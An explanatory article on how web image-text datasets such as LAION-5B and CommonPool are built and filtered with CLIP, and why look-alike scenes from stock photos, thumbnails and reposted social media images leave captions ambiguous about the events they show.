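# Look-alike scenes and ambiguous captions in web image training data

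## How pictures and text from the web become training data

A photograph taken from the street at night shows a living-room window full of orange flames. The house may be on fire, or a large television may be playing a film of a log fire. At thumbnail size, the two scenes can look nearly the same, and a caption such as "fire at home" fits both.

Computer vision models, the programs that sort, search and describe pictures, learn largely from billions of web pictures and the text that appeared beside them. Each picture and its text form one training example, called an *image-text pair*. The *event* is what physically happened in front of the camera, as opposed to how it looks in the picture. Two pictures that look nearly the same but show different events, like the burning house and the television, are a *look-alike pair*. *Caption ambiguity* means that a caption fits more than one event the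 picture could show.

An unclear picture or a vague caption does little harm alone, because the other half of the pair can resolve the doubt if it is clear. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, treats a picture and its description as two projections of one hidden state of the world. In the window example, both projections have lost the same detail. What can a model learn about which event occurred when the picture and caption both fit several?

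### From web page to image-text pair

Most of what outsiders know about how such data is made comes from two public collections. LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) documents how it was built. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes CommonPool, which followed a year later as the raw material for a research competition in choosing training data. Both collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A snapshot from the time of LAION-5B covered around 3 billion pages.

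A program first searches the code of these pages for images with *alt text*, which a web page attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. It copies each image's address and alt text, and skips images that have no alt text. In *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation of LAION-5B, Buschek and Thorp put the share of web images with alt text at under 40%. They also point out that site owners often write alt text with search rankings in mind, so it may not describe the picture fully.

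The rest of the page is not saved. According to the dataset's datasheet, *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, a record holds the image address, the caption, the width and height, the language, and a few scores that software computed. It has no field for the headline, the article or the date. If the photograph of the window came from a local news report, the article may well have named the street and the fire brigade, while the alt text gave one word. Information that helps identify the event is its *context*, and the context outside the frame is lost at this first step, before any filtering.

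Dataset builders then remove duplicates and download the pictures. Gadre and colleagues took every snapshot from 2014 to 2022 and removed repeated pairs of address and text, which left about 88 billion candidates. They tried to download about 40 billion of the pictures and obtained 16.8 billion. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues discarded texts of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, along with redundant, oversized or possibly malicious images.

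This step removes only some duplicates. A picture that sits at two addresses, or appears with two different texts, can enter CommonPool as two separate pairs, and near-duplicates remain in LAION-5B, according to its datasheet. Look-alike pictures are not duplicates, because they record different events, but a stricter program that judged by appearance alone could mistake one for a copy of the other and delete it.

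A filter for sexual and other unsafe content then removed about 19% of CommonPool's downloads. The team also removed another 3% of the downloads because they closely resembled pictures in the competition's tests. They then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from what remained.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a text

Much of the text that accompanies web pictures does not describe them. In an older collection of 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, many titles were automatic file names and many descriptions were camera settings. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI kept only the photographs with titles or descriptions in ordinary English, which left about 15 million. Billions of pairs are too many to sort by hand, so the makers of LAION-5B sorted theirs with CLIP, an existing model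 introduced in the same paper.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for texts. Each is an *encoder*, a network that turns its input into an *embedding*: a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. Both encoders produce lists of the same length, which makes a picture directly comparable with a sentence. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. If each list is read as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

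cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

At the start of training these numbers are meaningless. *Contrastive training* gives them meaning by adjusting both encoders so that the numbers for matching pictures and texts become more similar and those for non-matching ones become less similar. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on a collection of 400 million pairs, in batches of 32,768. Each picture in a batch is compared with every text in it, which gives 32,768 matching pairings and more than a billion non-matching ones.

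The team first tried to train a model to predict the words of each caption, but learning was slow because the descriptions, comments and other text that appear beside pictures vary so much. Training the model to predict only which text as a whole belonged to which picture made learning four times as efficient. This task is also easier. The caption "Fire at home", for example, only has to match its own picture better than the other pictures in the batch, most of which will have nothing to do with fire. It can do so whether the flames are in the room or on a screen.

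A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories without any labelled examples for the task, which is called *zero-shot classification*. The user writes each category into a sentence, typically "A photo of a {label}", and the text encoder turns the sentences into embeddings. CLIP then picks the category whose sentence embedding is closest to the picture's. It reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures. For the window, the candidate sentences might be "a photo of a house fire" and "a photo of a fire on a television". CLIP would split its probability between the two and pick the higher one, even if the picture didn't show enough to tell which was correct.

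Radford and colleagues found ambiguity in the labels. ImageNet has one category for cranes that lift and another for cranes that fly, and the word "crane" alone doesn't show which is meant. In a set of pet pictures, "boxer" could also mean an athlete, and adding "a type of pet" to the sentence containing the label helped. This fix works because whoever writes the label knows which meaning is right, whereas people who assemble billions of image-text pairs from the web don't know whether the house in a given picture was burning.

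### The cut-off and what it tests

The LAION-5B team used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each picture and its English alt text, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.28. For other languages, they used a multilingual version of CLIP and a cut-off of 0.26. This filtering removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. Of the remaining 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion are in English and 2.26 billion are in other languages. The other 1.27 billion have text, often the name of a product or place, whose language the software could not determine.

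Buschek and Thorp looked at the pairs close to the minimum score because so much depends on its exact value. About 16% of the collection scores within 0.01 of the minimum, and raising it by that amount would have removed 937 million pairs. Only 22,645 pairs score above 0.5, and the highest-scoring pairs are mostly pictures containing writing that the alt text repeats.

CommonPool comes without a cut-off, so that researchers can try their own. Gadre and colleagues trained the same type of CLIP model on different selections from the pool, with the same amount of computation each time:

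| Selection from CommonPool | Pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3% |
| The roughly 30% with the highest CLIP scores | 3.8 billion | 76.4% |
| High CLIP score, and a picture similar to those in ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

The smallest selection was released as a separate dataset, DataComp-1B. Filtering by CLIP score became common because it improved results on ImageNet. But ImageNet tests whether a model can name the kind of thing in a picture, and a model trained on a selection that does well there may not be any better at telling look-alike events apart.

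The score measures how well a text fits a picture. A caption that fits five possible events can pass as easily as a caption that fits only one, and so can a false caption if it matches what the picture appears to show. A true caption about something invisible, such as the cause of a fire, might even score lower than a bland one, since CLIP can compare it only with the pixels. Buschek and Thorp stress that the method is circular, because a model whose own training data OpenAI has never disclosed determines what later models will learn from. If CLIP places the burning house and the television at nearly the same point, their captions get nearly the same scores, and the filter can't favour the caption that names the right event.

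### What the leading laboratories disclose

It is uncertain how well these two collections represent the data used to train commercial models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) lists the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen among the systems trained on LAION-5B, although the collection's makers advised against using it in products. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023, after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and in 2024 published a cleaned version with, by its own count, 5,526,641,167 image-text pairs. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, but Hong and colleagues say it is unclear whether any widely used commercial model has been trained on CommonPool, because companies often don't disclose their training data.

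European law has made training data only a little more transparent. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has enforced a rule that providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, counts 80 such summaries and 46 models that still lack one. It grades the summaries from A+ to F. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

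OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the company obtained private collections of text, images, video and audio from third parties, but describes them only as covering a diverse set of domains. Outsiders cannot tell from this how many of the pictures came with captions, or who wrote the captions. Findings about LAION-5B or CommonPool therefore apply to the leading commercial models only by analogy.

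### From encoders to vision-language models and robots

Web captions influence far more than image search, because other systems reuse the encoders trained on them. One widely used CLIP-type encoder is Google's SigLIP 2. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the encoder was trained on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts in 109 languages. During training, the encoder processed 40 billion image-text samples, including many repeats.

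A *vision-language model* takes pictures and text and answers in text. Usually, a vision encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, a connecting module converts these into a form the language model can read, and the language model writes the answer. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the common order of training. Developers first train a vision encoder or, more often, take an existing one, and then fit the connector to an already trained language model. Next, they train all the parts together on instructions and answers, and may finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. They may use many captions again during this process. For example, general captions make up 64% of the data in the main pretraining stage of *Penguin-VL* (2026).

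Some recent developers have dropped the separately trained encoder. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note that most models still use one, but that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model. They also note that a few models have no encoder. In experiments at Meta and New York University, they trained every variant on the same data with the same total computation, and models with an encoder trained from scratch answered questions about pictures as well as those with a pretrained one.

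That result weakens the case that the contrastive stage alone passes on the ambiguity of web captions, since a model can skip the stage and do just as well on those tests. Skipping it does not remove the web pairs, because the joint training uses them too. Brown and colleagues trained their encoders on the original alt text, but for the joint training they used *recaptioning*, which replaces web captions with descriptions written by a model. The pictures still came from the web, and the model that described them had no access to the events they showed.

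Web images and text also reach robots indirectly, through vision-language models. A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model further trained to output a robot's movements, usually by imitating recorded demonstrations. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes the typical starting point as a large vision-language model pretrained on image-text data from the internet. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes what two well-known examples are built from. OpenVLA combines the language model Llama 2 with two vision encoders, one of which is SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. π0 adds a movement module to the vision-language model PaliGemma.

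In some of these systems, training on robot data does not change the visual part. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached a newly trained action module to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and kept those parameters fixed. The action module can therefore use only the distinctions between scenes that are already present in the features it receives. The choice of vision-language model mattered most when the team altered the objects or surroundings of familiar simulated tasks. In those tests, the robot succeeded in 45.1% of attempts with the largest model and in at most 31.3% with the smaller ones.

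Size alone does not explain the pattern, because one model with 32 billion parameters did worse on the altered tasks than a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family. Yu and colleagues also did not vary the pretraining data while keeping everything else about the models the same, so their comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from web pictures and captions.

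## What stock photographs, thumbnails and social media posts supply

Some parts of the web are more likely than others to supply look-alike pairs. Stock photographers stage scenes that many customers can use. Thumbnails shrink a picture or represent a whole video with one frame. On social media, people repost old photographs when something similar happens.

### Stock photographs

A stock photograph is a ready-made picture that customers license from an image bank such as Getty Images, Shutterstock or Alamy. According to *Inside the image factory* (2001), the business took its modern form in the 1970s and 1980s and came to supply a substantial share of the pictures in advertisements, packaging, corporate marketing and websites. In *The image factory* (2003), the communications scholar Paul Frosh attributed about 70% of the images that define consumer cultures to the commercial image industry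 as a whole.

An image bank earns most from a picture it can sell many times, so it has reason to prefer pictures that fit many stories. Disegno's *Stock Creep* summarises a later paper in which Frosh describes stock photographs as generic in style and ambiguous in content, which lets them suit different users.

Aiello (2022), in *Perfect Strangers in the City*, describes how photographers pose people against blank or blurred backgrounds so that they look like types rather than particular individuals. Aiello calls the loss of surroundings *decontextualization*, a term from David Machin's 2004 study of image banks. It removes the context inside the frame that would help a viewer work out what happened. Machin also argued that a handful of dominant banks had created a worldwide visual language built on formulas. If that is right, photographers working independently will keep producing much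 the same picture.

For *Visualizing teens and technology*, Thurlow, Aiello and Portmann (2019) searched Getty Images, Shutterstock and Alamy for pictures of teenagers and technology and took the top 200 results from each. Five researchers coded all 600. They rated 82% as low or medium in context, meaning little or no background detail or explicit setting. Only one person appeared in 44% of the pictures, and people were really looking at each other in just 2%. The sample covers a single theme, and the ratings do not show whether any two of the pictures look alike. But when a photograph shows a teenager staring at a phone whose screen is out of view, a caption could equally well say that the teenager is reading a friend's joke or a threat.

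News organisations use these pictures heavily. Thurlow and colleagues also collected 228 online news stories about young people and technology from 2014 and 2015. They traced the source of 210 of the pictures, and 73% of those came from image banks. They then searched the web for other uses of some of the pictures. The *Irish Times* had used one photograph of hands on a keyboard for a story that ranked Irish teenagers among the best at using the internet and another that said teenagers were not very good at it. The same photograph appeared with an Algerian report on digital crime and on the cover of a book about online education. The *Telegraph* used one picture of four young people with phones for two stories a month apart. One reported that mobile phones posed no health risk, and the other that long periods of texting could shorten life.

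The printed captions were no more reliable. The New York *Daily News* ran a photo of a young woman sitting and smiling with a laptop and headphones above a caption about cyberbullying. Mismatches like this are less certain to reach training data, because a headline or printed caption gets in only if the site has repeated it in the alt text. Thurlow and colleagues did not examine alt text.

A stock photograph may also appear to record an event that never took place. *Ordinary and Extraordinary Images* (2022), a study of posters in Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, points out that photographers stage stock scenes with models, yet the results often look like snapshots. Thurlow and colleagues found moderate or slightly muted colours in 97% of their 600 pictures, which made staged scenes look more like reporting. Suppose an image bank sells a picture of a masked man climbing through a window,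 captioned "burglar breaking into a house". The caption fits the scene, but the man is an actor posing for a photographer. A training program would treat the picture exactly as it would treat a photograph of a real break-in.

Image banks sell pictures of real events, which they call *editorial*, as well as staged pictures, which they call *creative*, and a search can return both. The keywords are often vague. *Ordinary and Extraordinary Images* reports that a search for either pro-life or pro-choice activists often returns pictures of both groups, because vague keywords put each picture in front of more customers. Vague labelling is an old practice. Cabinet (2006) describes how a well-known picture archive filed a baby portrait of its founder, Otto Bettmann, under several categories, some of which nothing in the picture supported.

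One editorial photograph in the referendum study shows an elderly woman in a rain poncho at a protest in Dublin in January 2013, holding a poster with a stock photograph of a smiling mother and her baby. Like the fire on the television, the mother and baby appear only in an image within the photograph. The bank's longer description does not help much, because it opens with the aims of a campaign organisation rather than what is happening in the photograph.

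Since image generators arrived, a stock picture may show a scene that never took place. In November 2023 the Australian news site Crikey reported that Adobe's image bank was selling AI-generated pictures of the war between Israel and Hamas, and that some small websites had published them without saying they were artificial.

Developers also add generated pictures to training collections on purpose. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe an open collection of 103.8 million image-text pairs for training image generators. About 13.8 million of the pictures, or 13%, came from three existing generators. For some of these, the team took captions that vision-language models had written for real photographs in the collection and had a language model expand them into prompts. The caption of a real kitchen fire photograph could therefore lead to a similar picture of a fire that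 never happened. The team does not report how often the new pictures resembled the originals.

### Thumbnails

Image banks show small previews for free and charge for the full-size files. They usually print a watermark across the large versions that visitors can see. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined image-text pairs from stock sites in CommonPool and found large pictures with watermarks and thumbnails without them. The thumbnails therefore lack a clue that the scene came from an image bank.

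Some captions identify a picture as a stock photograph. *improved aesthetics 6.5plus*, a subset of LAION's data, includes a 240 by 160 pixel picture of Moraine Lake in Canada with a caption that ends in "royalty free stock images". In *laion aesthetics 12m umap*, a 338 by 470 pixel picture of Bruges at night has a long and precise caption that ends in "stock photo". These words don't show whether anyone staged the scene. The lake and the Bruges canal are both real, so a model that learned to treat "stock photo" as a sign of acting would be wrong about both pictures.

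A picture of 240 by 160 pixels has fewer than 40,000 pixels. The frame of a television, or the reflection that reveals a pane of glass, may take up only a few of them. Many of the original CLIP models lose this detail anyway, because they shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it. Small previews matter more for newer models that process pictures at higher resolution, since no later step can restore the missing detail. Some builders now leave small files out. Aubin and colleagues dropped every picture with fewer than 512 by 512 pixels from their two largest sources, which would exclude both examples.

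On video sites, a thumbnail is the still picture that viewers see before they press play. YouTube offers the uploader a few frames from the video, and many uploaders can add their own picture instead. Either kind of thumbnail can fail to show what happened in the video. A single frame doesn't show what came before or after it. A man lying on a gym floor may have collapsed or may be resting between two sets of sit-ups, and a few seconds of video would show which. Uploaders also want clicks, so they have a reason to choose the frame that looks most alarming. A picture they add themselves may not come from the video at all.

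This account of video thumbnails is based on how the sites work, not on measurements of training data. The available counts of web collections group pictures by website or image server. They don't separate video frames from other pictures or compare frames with their source videos.

### Social media posts

After an earthquake or a bombing, people often share photographs of an earlier one. The picture is unaltered and may show the kind of damage the post describes, so only the stated time and place are false. Researchers call this *out-of-context* use. It is hard to detect because the picture fits the text, and two datasets from 2021 made it possible to measure this difficulty.

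Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, started from photographs and captions published by four large news organisations. For each caption, their software looked for a different real photograph that would pass as its illustration. It used several methods:

- It compared the caption with other pictures, using CLIP embeddings.
- It looked for photographs whose own captions had a similar meaning.
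- It looked for the same person in another situation.
- It looked for the same type of place.

The result was a large set of false pairs, each combining a genuine image with a genuine caption. The team mixed them with an equal number of true pairs and trained a CLIP model to tell the two apart. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test may be harder for CLIP than ordinary reuse, because the team used CLIP to help choose some of the false matches. It still fairly represents the problem CLIP filtering faces, because a false pair gets through the filter only if CLIP scores it as a good match.

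Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2022) built a system that checked each photograph and caption against evidence from the web. It searched for other pages with the same photograph and for other photographs that matched the caption. It reached about 85% on the same dataset. The large gain came from this outside context, which web collections lack.

For *COSMOS* (2021), Aneja, Bregler and Nießner collected about 200,000 pictures with 450,000 captions from news sites, blogs and social media. Many of the pictures had more than one caption. They trained a network to find the part of a picture that a caption refers to, by rewarding it for matching pictures with their own captions rather than with captions from elsewhere. Given a photograph and two captions, the system flags the photograph as probably out of context if both captions refer to the same part of it but differ in meaning. It was right in about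 85% of test cases. That figure is not comparable with the one for NewsCLIPpings, which tests whether a single caption matches a picture.

The method could not run directly on a web collection because it needs two captions for the same photograph, and a training record has only one. The same photograph may well appear again with other text, but someone would first have to find and group the copies.

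These results also do not show how often reused pictures enter training data. Both datasets contain mismatches that were deliberately collected or constructed, so their proportion of false pairs reflects that design rather than how common such pairs are on the web. The text of a social media post may also differ from the alt text of its picture, so the photograph might enter the training data with another description and without the post's false claim.

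Buschek and Thorp report that Pinterest, a site where users collect pictures on themed boards, makes the captions on its pages from alt text, so users learned to write alt text before posting a picture. Many of these pictures come from other websites, so the person writing the text may know only what the scene looks like. For example, a user who saves a picture of flames in a living room to a board called "cosy evenings" has probably not checked where the flames were.

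It can be difficult to find out later how old a picture is. Hong and colleagues looked up one million image addresses from CommonPool in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and found a record for only 22.7% of them. The date shows when the archive first recorded the address, but the photograph may be many years older.

### How much of the training data comes from these sources

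Several audits have counted the pictures in open collections by source. The audits cover different collections at different stages of filtering, so their percentages cannot be added or read as a trend.

| Collection | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Pairs from selected websites, out of 5.85 billion | Pinterest about 155 million (2.6%), Shopify 140 million (2.4%), SlidePlayer 72 million (1.2%) |
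| LAION-Aesthetics, score 6 and above | Pairs per image server, out of 12,096,835 | Pinterest 1,043,949 (8.6%), Fine Art America 601,106 (5.0%), 123RF 497,244 (4.1%), Shopify 241,632 (2.0%), SmugMug 225,582 (1.9%) |
| CommonPool, small version | Share of pairs that pass the CLIP filter, by type of website | Stock photo sites highest, 20 percentage points above the next type |
| MONET | Pictures removed because of their web domain, out of about 109.6 million | 2.42 million (2.2%), from a list that includes stock photo sites |

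The LAION-5B figures come from Buschek and Thorp. Shopify hosts online shops, whose owners often write alt text for search engines. One caption that Buschek and Thorp reproduce is "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". Shops can supply look-alikes too, although they rarely photograph events. A shop that sells electric fireplaces will picture them switched on, and a brand name in the alt text does not show that the flames are artificial. SlidePlayer, which stores slide presentations, seems to fill in alt text automatically from the words on each slide. The alt text then matches those words but may have little to do with a photograph on the slide.

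In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Willison (2022) describes how he and Andy Baio made 12 million pictures from LAION-Aesthetics searchable and counted the servers they came from. LAION selected LAION-Aesthetics from its English pairs with a program that predicts how attractive people will find an image. According to Buschek and Thorp, the program learned partly from ratings of 250,000 photographs on a website for photography contests. Because the program predicts attractiveness, a well-lit photograph of a staged accident could easily score higher than a blurred photograph of a real one.

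Pinterest's share of this selection is more than three times its share of LAION-5B, while Shopify's share is slightly lower here than in LAION-5B. The two counts may define a website slightly differently, but the difference for Pinterest is so large that selecting pictures for their appearance probably explains some of it. The image bank 123RF alone supplied about one picture in 24. Stock photographs must make up a larger share than that, because other banks also supplied pictures and many stock photographs appear on customers' own websites.

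Hong and colleagues asked a different question, namely which websites benefit from the CLIP filter. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the 30% with the highest scores. A website's share of the result then depends on its *pass rate*, the fraction of its pairs that survive:

share after filtering = share before filtering × pass rate / 0.30

Filtering would double the share of a site with a 60% pass rate. Among websites with at least 10,000 pairs in the sample, most of the 20 with the highest pass rates were image banks or online shops. Pinterest was common in the data but was not among those 20. The team also sorted about 400,000 pairs by type of website, and stock photo sites had a much higher pass rate than any other type. They made up a small part of the unfiltered pairs, far less than shops or personal blogs.

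Image banks probably do well in CLIP filtering because they describe what is visible, in plain English, for customers who search by keyword, and CLIP compares a text only with what the image shows. Hong and colleagues caution that their figures are correlations, and that differences in how websites write alt text could explain some of them. Either way, stock pictures make up a larger share of the data after filtering than before.

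Pairs from a list of popular news sites scored above average, particularly pairs from American and British sites, but the much broader category of news and media sites passed less often than average. A CLIP filter therefore tends to keep pictures from sites that sell staged scenes and to discard more pictures from sites that mostly report real events, apart from some of the best-known English-language ones.

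The MONET figure shows how much Aubin and colleagues removed by excluding known stock providers, but it is a poor estimate of how many stock photographs the web supplies. They had already cut their two largest sources from more than 2.8 billion pictures to about 91 million by rejecting small and unattractive ones, and the small ones would have included many previews. Their list of excluded domains names Dreamstime, Shutterstock, Freepik, Getty and Unsplash among others, but it also covers domains that are not image banks. Right after excluding these domains, they removed another 3.36 million pictures that probably had watermarks, some of which may have been stock photographs on other websites.

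None of these audits counts look-alike pairs. They can establish that a picture came from an image bank or a shop, but not whether another picture in the collection looks nearly the same and shows a different event. The number of such pairs in any large web collection is therefore unknown, as is the share that comes from stock photographs, thumbnails or social media. Checking by hand is not feasible. Buschek and Thorp calculate that looking at each picture in LAION-5B for one second would take one person 781 years of full-time work.

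Software could list candidates for a count of look-alike pairs. Aubin and colleagues used a copy-detection network to compute an embedding for each picture, then compared each picture with its 64 nearest neighbours. They treated pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.75 as copies and kept only one, which removed 5.22 million pictures. They kept both pictures when the similarity was lower, including different frames from the same series. But the similarity score cannot show whether the events differ. Some pairs treated as copies differ only in the background, which may be the only part of the picture that shows which event took place. Somebody would still have to find out what happened in each picture, usually from little more than the alt text.

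## When pictures look alike and the events differ

Two pictures form a look-alike pair if they record physically different events and a person or model that sees only one picture could mistake its event for the other. The pictures don't have to match pixel for pixel, since moving a camera a few centimetres changes most pixels without changing the event. Image size also matters. The burning house and the television, for example, may form a pair only as thumbnails.

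### What can differ behind the same appearance

Some look-alike pictures show things with different causes. A white plume above a factory may be steam or smoke. *Industrial Smoke Detection and Visualization* (2018) describes software that looks for smoke in fixed-camera pictures of a coke refinery that a community in Pittsburgh was monitoring. The software has to exclude steam and shadows. Some frames show steam and smoke mixed together, so a single label does not always fit.

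A thing and its depiction can also look the same. A person waiting at a bus stop and a life-size person on the bus stop's poster may take up the same area of an image, but the difference affects whether a self-driving car should brake. The house fire and the fire on the television are another example.

A photo of a staged accident can look like a photo of a real one because both show a real person, and an actor's stage make-up can look like a victim's wound. VERI, a test of emergency recognition, pairs real emergencies with harmless scenes that resemble them.

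Other pairs of events differ only in what happened before or after the picture was taken. A photograph of a man in mid-air above a swimming pool could equally show a jump or a fall, depending on whether he bent his knees or slipped on the tiles half a second earlier.

The difference between two events may be a property that an ordinary camera doesn't record. Steel starts to glow visibly at roughly 500 °C, so a pan at 300 °C looks like a cold one. A closed box looks the same whether it's full or empty.

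### Three grades of ambiguity

The type of pair doesn't determine how hard it is to resolve. That depends on where the missing information is.

Ambiguity is *subtle* when the answer is in the pixels but easy to miss, like a thin television frame around flames. It is *context-dependent* when the picture fits several events and outside information, such as a news article or data from a second sensor, settles which one occurred. *CODIS* (2024), a benchmark for vision-language models, focuses on these cases, where outside information changes how a model should interpret an image. Ambiguity is *unresolvable* when no surviving evidence would settle which event occurred.

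*Entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, makes these grades precise. For a picture x it is

H(E | x) = − Σ p(e | x) log₂ p(e | x)

E is the unknown event, and p(e | x) is the share of event e among the scenes that would produce picture x. The sum runs over the possible events. The result is 0 bits when only one event fits and 1 bit when two events are equally likely. Adding context c gives H(E | x, c), which uses the shares among scenes that fit both the picture and the context.

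| Grade | Uncertainty given the picture | Uncertainty given the picture and context |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Context-dependent | High | Near 0 |
| Unresolvable | High | High, whatever context is available |

These probabilities describe scenes in the world, and a model's confidence can differ greatly from them. A model may assign 99% probability to one event when the picture fits two equally well.

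Suppose 30% of the white plumes that look like the one in a picture are smoke and the rest are steam. Given only the picture, the uncertainty about whether the plume is smoke or steam is 0.88 bits. Suppose also that a thermal camera gives a cool reading for 84% of the steam plumes and 4% of the smoke plumes. Among 1,000 such plumes, 588 of the 700 steam plumes and 12 of the 300 smoke plumes would give a cool reading. A cool reading therefore lowers the chance of smoke to 12 in 600, or 2%, and the uncertainty to 0.14 bits.

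The other 400 plumes give a warm reading, and 288 of them (72%) are smoke. This leaves 0.86 bits of uncertainty, slightly less than the original 0.88. Averaged over both readings, the thermal camera cuts the uncertainty to 0.43 bits. Context never raises uncertainty on average, but it can in a single case. If only 2% of such plumes were smoke, a warm reading would raise the chance of smoke to 11% and the uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.50 bits.

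More pictures would not replace the thermal camera. Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from having seen too few examples, and *aleatoric* if further examples of the same kind cannot remove it. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, so the model stays uncertain however many sales it sees. Adding the location lowers the average uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same argument with two overlapping classes that become separable once the learner has a second feature.

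*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that when different events produce the same picture, even unlimited data only supplies "mixed supervision", meaning the same input with different labels. If 30% of the plumes that look alike are smoke, a billion correctly labelled examples could at best teach a model to answer "30% smoke".

The grade also depends on how much of the page a dataset keeps. If a news article identifies the plume as steam, the picture is context-dependent for anyone reading the page, but unresolvable for a model trained only on the picture and the alt text "factory at dawn".

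When a model is unsure about a picture, it is often unclear whether the picture lacks the answer (aleatoric uncertainty) or the model hasn't learned to find it (epistemic uncertainty). One approach is to train several models separately and compare their answers. Heiss and colleagues compare this to consulting several doctors, who may all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis or may confidently give contradictory ones. The first result suggests that the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the second that it is epistemic. The method can fail because neural networks tend to stay overconfident on inputs unlike their training data, and models trained on the same data may share a mistake.

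When a picture's meaning depends on context, a model should respond that more information is needed. *SafeGesture* (2026) tested whether five vision-language models do this with hand gestures in safety scenarios. The models could answer that a gesture was ambiguous and that someone should verify it, which was correct for a quarter of the items. Scores for this answer combined precision (how often it was right when the model gave it) with recall (how many of the ambiguous cases the model caught). GPT-4o scored 43.3 out of 100, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.8, and the other three scored zero. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025, so current models may do better.

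### Related problems

A model can confuse steam with smoke for several reasons that have nothing to do with look-alike pairs.

| Problem | Test case | How it differs from a look-alike pair |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | A picture plainly shows smoke, and an annotator clicks "steam" by mistake | A second look at the same picture corrects the label |
| Near-duplicate images | A website publishes one photograph of steam twice, once cropped | Both pictures record the same event |
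| Adversarial example | An attacker calculates tiny pixel changes that make a model call steam smoke | The event is the same before and after the change, and people still see steam |
| Spurious correlation | Every smoke picture in the training data includes a brick chimney, so a model calls any plume from a brick chimney smoke | The chimney misleads the model, even if the plume is plainly steam |
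| Distribution shift | A model trained on summer pictures meets thick winter steam for the first time | Training on winter pictures corrects the error, if the pictures contain the answer |

Look-alike pairs often cause label noise, because an annotator who cannot tell steam from smoke has to guess. But a collection can contain look-alike pairs even when every label is correct. A cleaning program that searches for similar pictures with conflicting labels could then flag a correct pair as a mistake and delete the examples that show the difference.

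Distribution shift can also change the right answer for the same picture. At a factory where fires are rare, the white plume from the example might be smoke 2% of the time. A model that learned a probability of 30% elsewhere would be wrong there, and sharper pictures would not necessarily help.

### Whether people can tell the pairs apart

For *Project RISE* (2020), Hsu, Huang and colleagues collected 12,567 daytime clips from cameras monitoring three industrial sites, and asked volunteers which clips showed smoke. The clips often showed steam, which can be mistaken for smoke. Each clip has 36 frames and covers about six minutes, so viewers could watch how a plume changed. Many volunteers still labelled clips wrongly in the first workshops, and the team then added a tutorial on the difference between smoke and steam.

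The team later compared the labels on 720 of the clips with the researchers' own. When volunteers marked a clip as smoke, the researchers agreed 98% of the time. The volunteers caught 83% of the 392 clips that the researchers had marked as smoke, missing about 67. For paid crowd workers who had completed the tutorial and passed enough quality checks, the figures were 94% and 89%.

People can learn to see the difference, so most of the ambiguity in these clips seems to be subtle. The figures probably overstate how well volunteers do in general, because the system discarded a volunteer's batch of 16 clips unless they labeled all four clips with known answers correctly. The researchers judged the same footage, so their agreement with the volunteers shows that trained viewers interpret a clip in the same way, but it doesn't show how often both groups mistook steam for smoke.

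When two events look the same in a picture, annotators who see only the picture have to guess which one it shows. A model trained on their labels learns what annotators tend to guess, and its test score measures how often it agrees with them, not how often it identifies the event correctly. For such events, a reliable label has to come from a measurement or from someone who knows what happened.

### Pretended actions and single frames

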